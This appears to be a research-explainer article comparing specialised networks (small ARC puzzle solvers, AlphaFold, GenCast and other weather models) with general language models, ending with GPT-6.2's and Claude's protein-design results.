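Training on some ARC puzzles helps somewhat with others. HRM's score rose from 31% to 41% when its training included puzzles outside the test. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), a TRM already trained on 1,280 public puzzles needed only brief further training on the contest's puzzles. It scored 6.67% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles within the contest's compute limit, which TRM's original training would have far exceeded.

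Jolicoeur-Martineau also points out that these networks can give only one fixed answer to each input. That works for a Sudoku, which has exactly one solution, but it is an obstacle for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing a summary or a travel plan.

Looping, or running the same layers several times, may prove more useful than the puzzle networks. Glass and colleagues cite research on language models that do this, including work on how such models scale. But those models still learn from text, so if they succeed, they will make pretraining more efficient without replacing it.

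### General models overtake the specialists

While researchers refined the small networks, general language models improved much faster on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025) reported the scores below for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's score for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
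| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| October 2025 | TRM (public puzzles) | 7.8% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added refinement software | 54% |
| November 2026 | Glass and colleagues' variant of TRM (public puzzles) | 8.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

The small networks were not clearly cheaper to use, either. ARC Prize's copy of TRM cost $2.10 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle because it needed training for the test, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 and scored six times as high. Pretraining Claude cost far more than training TRM, but Anthropic can spread that cost over the model's other uses. GPT-6.2 Astra is also a general product, which OpenAI sells for coding and office work, and it does well on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3.

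This rise is not evidence for text-only scaling. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes the earlier gains on ARC-AGI-1 to a shift from massive pretraining towards more computation at test time. Refinement loops also helped large models. The software that the company Poetiq added to Gemini 3 Pro raised its score from 31% to 54% without changing the model, but increased the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31.

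Familiarity with the format probably also helped. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour for each digit although the prompt never mentioned colours, which suggests that its training data included many ARC puzzles. The scored puzzles are hidden, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers, but some of its skill may be specific to this kind of puzzle.

Systems that run offline on modest hardware have improved nearly as much. Faisal reports that the winning score in ARC Prize's annual contest rose from 24% in 2025, for an entry that included parts based on TRM, to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another 2026 entry, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. That entry compresses an open 176-billion-parameter language model to fit on four small chips, and several copies of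 the model write and test programs that transform the grids. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

### Unreasonable Labs and symbolic hybrids

Unreasonable Labs, the start-up that proposed a 3D-printed sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing, also claims that a different architecture can do what language models can't. Yuan Cao, its chief executive and a former DeepMind scientist, told the publication Transformer that a language model is like a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters, but that "there are always some small holes in it". The symbolic part of his system is meant to fill those holes by working with explicit concepts and the links between them. The company raised $13.5 million in March 2026.

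The butterfly-wing design does little to support his argument. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a similar one by itself, and scientists have published papers on such lattices for decades, so a language model could have learned the idea from its training data. To show that the symbolic part helps, the company would have to test the same language model on new design problems with and without that part, then build and measure the designs.

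ARC-AGI-2 provides a rough version of that test. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain each puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, more than TRM, at a few thousandths of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The neural system had won with 24%, but possibly on different hidden puzzles, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

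## Specialised networks for proteins and weather

General language models soon overtook the small puzzle networks, but specialised networks have been far more useful in biology and weather forecasting. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and weather services now run learned forecasting models daily. None of these systems learned from ordinary text. By late 2026, general language models could also do some protein design work.

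### How AlphaFold 2 works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. There are 20 standard amino acids, so biologists write a protein's sequence as a string of letters. Working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of proteins with known structures at around 100,000, compared with billions of known sequences.

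The best clue to a protein's shape comes from evolution. As *Starting at Go* explains, amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together, even if they are far apart in the chain. For example, a positively charged amino acid may attract a negatively charged one. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may stop working until a second mutation reverses the other. When many related proteins show such paired changes, the two positions are probably in contact.

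AlphaFold 2, the version from 2020, uses this clue as follows.

1. Software searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences in a table, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain. A second table has an entry for every pair of positions. For a chain of 300 amino acids, it has 90,000 entries.
2. A stack of 48 network blocks, called the Evoformer, refines the two tables together. In every block, the sequence table updates the pair table, and the pair table influences which parts of the sequence table attend to each other.
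3. Each block also updates the entry for two positions by looking at how both relate to a third. If A is 5 ångströms (Å) from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.)
4. A "structure module" treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them into place. It can break the chain temporarily, which lets it adjust different parts of the protein at the same time.
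5. The network feeds its results back through itself several times. It also estimates how reliable its prediction is for each amino acid.

The main training loss compares the predicted shape with the measured one from the viewpoint of every amino acid in turn:

L = average over all k and i of min(c, distance between x_i and y_i as seen from amino acid k)

Here x_i is the predicted position of atom i, y_i is its measured position, and c is a cap that keeps a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating. The position and orientation of the whole protein make no difference.

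Jumper and colleagues also trained on proteins whose structures nobody had measured. They used a trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 of these proteins, then trained a new network on the high-confidence predictions together with the measured structures. This improved accuracy considerably. Another training task, filling in hidden letters in the sequence table, came from language modelling.

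### The CASP test and AlphaFold's use in research

Every two years, an assessment called CASP tests methods for predicting protein structure. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures other laboratories have just solved or are about to solve. Entrants typically have three weeks to send in predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. A network can't have memorised the structures because they are not yet public.

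At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. With all atoms included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. CASP's main score, GDT_TS, averages the shares of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of the right place. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives AlphaFold 2's score as 0.88 out of 1 across 96 targets. AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside the contest, with a median backbone error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 protein chains with newer structures than any in its training data.

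Before AlphaFold's predictions, just 35% of human proteins had an entry in the main database of measured structures, and many entries covered only part of the protein, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. AlphaFold gave confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids in human proteins. Since 2022, a public database has offered more than 200 million predicted structures. Hassabis and Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with the protein designer David Baker.

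Google DeepMind cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. AlphaFold may not have caused the whole difference, since productive laboratories may have adopted it sooner. But the finding suggests that biologists use the predictions more to help with experiments than to replace them.

AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It relies less on related sequences, and a diffusion network replaces the structure module. This network starts with atoms in random positions and gradually moves them into place, without the rigid pieces and orientations of AlphaFold 2. Evidently, some of the geometry DeepMind built into AlphaFold 2 was unnecessary. But the new method sometimes predicts a neat structure for a part of a protein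 that has none.

Other developers have moved closer to the methods of language models. Biohub, a research organisation, trained a network called ESMC on about 2.8 billion protein sequences and released a structure predictor, ESMFold2, alongside it. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) compared predictors on 3,532 artificial proteins, 391 of which were known to bind to their targets. A fast version of ESMFold2 that needs no related sequences scored 0.62 at picking out the proteins that bind, against 0.55 for AlphaFold 3. The comparison tested the selection of designs rather than the prediction of structures, but it shows that pretraining on a huge number of sequences can partly replace looking up related ones.

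### Stepping the atmosphere forward

Conventional weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and repeatedly solve the equations of physics for each one on a supercomputer. A learned model instead predicts the next state of the atmosphere from recent ones. It is usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining historical observations with a physical model.

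Google DeepMind's GenCast trained on 40 years of this data. Its grid has a point every quarter of a degree, or about a million points. Each point has 84 values, such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights, so one state of the atmosphere is about 87 million numbers. GenCast makes a forecast in these steps.

1. It takes the current state and the state 12 hours earlier.
2. Starting with random noise, it produces a possible state for 12 hours ahead, using diffusion.
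3. It treats the result as the current state and repeats the process. Thirty steps give a 15-day forecast.
4. It runs the whole forecast again with different noise, typically 50 times, to show the range of possible weather.

Earlier learned models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, minimised squared error and produced a single forecast. When a storm could go either north or south, a blurred average of the two paths gave the lowest error. GenCast produces multiple forecasts, some with the storm going north and others with it going south.

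Forecasters judge such a set of forecasts, called an ensemble, by the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = average |X − y| − ½ × average |X − X′|

X and X′ are forecasts drawn from the ensemble and y is what happened. Lower scores are better. If the temperature turns out to be 20°, an ensemble with forecasts of 18° and 22° scores 2 − ½ × 2 = 1, while one with two forecasts of 22° scores 2. An ensemble scores better if the spread of its forecasts reflects the real uncertainty.

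*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the weather of 2019. GenCast scored better on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time, though this figure doesn't show how much better it scored. GenCast made one 15-day forecast in eight minutes on a single Google chip. ECMWF has improved its ensemble since 2019, notably by doubling its resolution in 2023.

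ECMWF put its own learned model, AIFS, into daily operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. It reports that AIFS beats its physics-based models by up to 20% on some measures and uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. ECMWF trained the ensemble network directly on a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The US agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a model that needs 0.3% of the computing power of its conventional counterpart.

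These services still run their physical models. The learned models need a physical model to turn scattered observations into a complete starting state, and they are less dependable in rare extremes. NOAA said the first version of its learned model was worse at forecasting the strength of tropical cyclones but better at forecasting their tracks further ahead. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) found that ECMWF's physical model beat several learned ones on record heat, cold and wind.

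Lack of examples seems to be part of the reason, since forty years of weather data contains few once-in-a-century storms. In a 2025 experiment, Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones from the training data of a learned model, and it could no longer forecast the strongest ones. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there, using what it had learned from other basins.

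### Why this recipe does not produce a general assistant

AlphaFold and GenCast had training data that recorded the right answers, because experimenters had measured the shapes of proteins and ECMWF had reconstructed past weather. The developers could therefore train for almost exactly what users wanted, a correct shape or a realistic range of forecasts. They also chose networks that suited the problem. They could then test their predictions against answers they could not influence, from CASP for proteins and from the weather itself, where new answers arrive every few hours.

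Most requests to an assistant have none of these advantages. There is no database of measured right answers to questions such as how to word a resignation letter, and people would disagree about what to measure. The input also has no fixed form. AlphaFold can process only molecules, and it can't explain its prediction to a student or decide which protein is worth studying. Text pretraining is a less exact way to learn any one of these tasks, but it covers nearly everything people write about.

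This suggests dividing the work, with a general model calling specialised networks as tools. A general model may also eventually contain enough knowledge to do without them, and proteins have provided an early test of this.

### GPT-6 and the design of new proteins

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code, without calling specialised biology models for the design itself (OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*). Users can describe the shape they want in words. For one target, the model proposed how two proteins might fit together, then wrote code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit.

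The main laboratory test used small proteins designed to bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from a Chinese news site. The protein company Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Of these, 18 bound to the immune protein IL-17A, 8 to VEGF-A, 5 to PD-L1, 3 to IL-7Rα and 1 to TrkA, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese report.

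The specialised models' help greatly affects how to interpret the 10.9%, because even an imperfect filter can raise a success rate many times over. If only 1% of a model's designs would bind, a filter that passed 80% of those and 7% of the rest would raise the success rate in the laboratory to about 10%. The result therefore shows that GPT-6.2 can produce usable shapes, but not how often it could design a working protein alone. OpenAI could find out how much GPT-6.2's shapes contributed by passing shapes from another source through the same sequence models and filter.

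GPT-6.2 can be roughly compared with RFdiffusion, a specialised network from 2023 that generates protein shapes. RFdiffusion's developers also used separate networks to write the sequences and select candidates, so GPT-6.2 did RFdiffusion's part of the job in OpenAI's test. RFdiffusion's original success rate was 19%, also on five targets. Both tests included three of the same targets, PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA, which accounted for only 9 of GPT-6.2's 35 successes. If OpenAI tested about the same number of designs for each target, GPT-6.2's success rate on these three was around 5%. The selection and the binding tests differed, but RFdiffusion seems to have done better.

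In a second round, the OpenAI models rewrote parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new versions of the loops that six small antibodies use to bind their target, 128 (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned pieces of therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) could still bind. The models changed the sequence itself here, but modifying an existing antibody is much easier than inventing a binding protein.

OpenAI also ran tests on a computer, without making the proteins.

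| Task | OpenAI's model | Specialised network |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed piece | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule into a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The 43.7% came from an unreleased internal model, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that test. The 93% came from GPT-6.2, but OpenAI warned that memorised answers may have affected some of the benchmarks. RFdiffusion is also an old model to compare against. Its successors include RFdiffusion3 and the Institute for Protein Design and NVIDIA's *RFD4-Proteina*.

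### Claude with the specialists' tools

Anthropic tried the other approach in August. Shanehsazzadeh, an employee, gave Claude models rented computing power and a prompt of about 16,000 words on how to run a design project, then let them work for 24 to 48 hours. Claude researched each target, chose where on its surface to bind, installed open-source design tools, and picked 30 designs per target. No person took part in the design decisions. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins.

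| System | What designed the shapes | What wrote the sequences | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion, 2023 | RFdiffusion | a specialised network | 19% |
| GPT-6.2 | GPT-6.2 | specialised networks | 35 of 322 (10.9%) |
| Claude | specialised networks that Claude ran | specialised networks that Claude ran | 354 of 1,320 (27%) |

Claude's designs included binders for 14 of 15 targets, and its ranking of them was informative, since 49% of its first choices bound. On RBX1, the target of an earlier open competition, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of the competition's 245. When a laboratory measured the best designs side by side, Claude's bound more than ten times as tightly as the competition's winner. The targets differed across the table's three rows, so the rates don't give an exact ranking of the systems.

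Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that "Claude did not suddenly learn protein physics". He credits its skill in organising the specialised models, and notes that one run took 12,500 hours on high-end chips. Specialised tools generated the initial sequences for all 1,315 designs whose origin Anthropic lists, which supports his argument. Comparing Claude with a fixed program that ran the same tools on the same budget would show how much Claude's decisions added. Regardless of how much physics Claude knows, its work was useful because it replaced days of an expert's time.

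Other evidence suggests that general models do learn a good deal about proteins. *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками и уже бросили вызов*, a Russian article by Губайловский from November, describes an experiment by Xinming Tu of the company Phylo. Tu asked general models to predict the sequences of little-studied bacterial proteins, and the newest Claude models did better than specialised networks trained on huge collections of sequences. Protein sequences are publicly available as strings of letters, so Claude's pretraining data may have included many of them or their close relatives. If so, the result would partly support training on text, provided that text includes databases.

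General models have made less progress on the problem that AlphaFold solved. OpenAI lists predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence as a weakness of its models, and it used specialised structure predictors to choose which designs to test.

Weather forecasting favours a specialised network because it requires so much output. GenCast produces 87 million numbers to predict the next 12 hours. A language model that wrote each number as a single token, at 1,000 tokens per second, would take about 24 hours to write them all. It would do better to call a weather model and explain the forecast.
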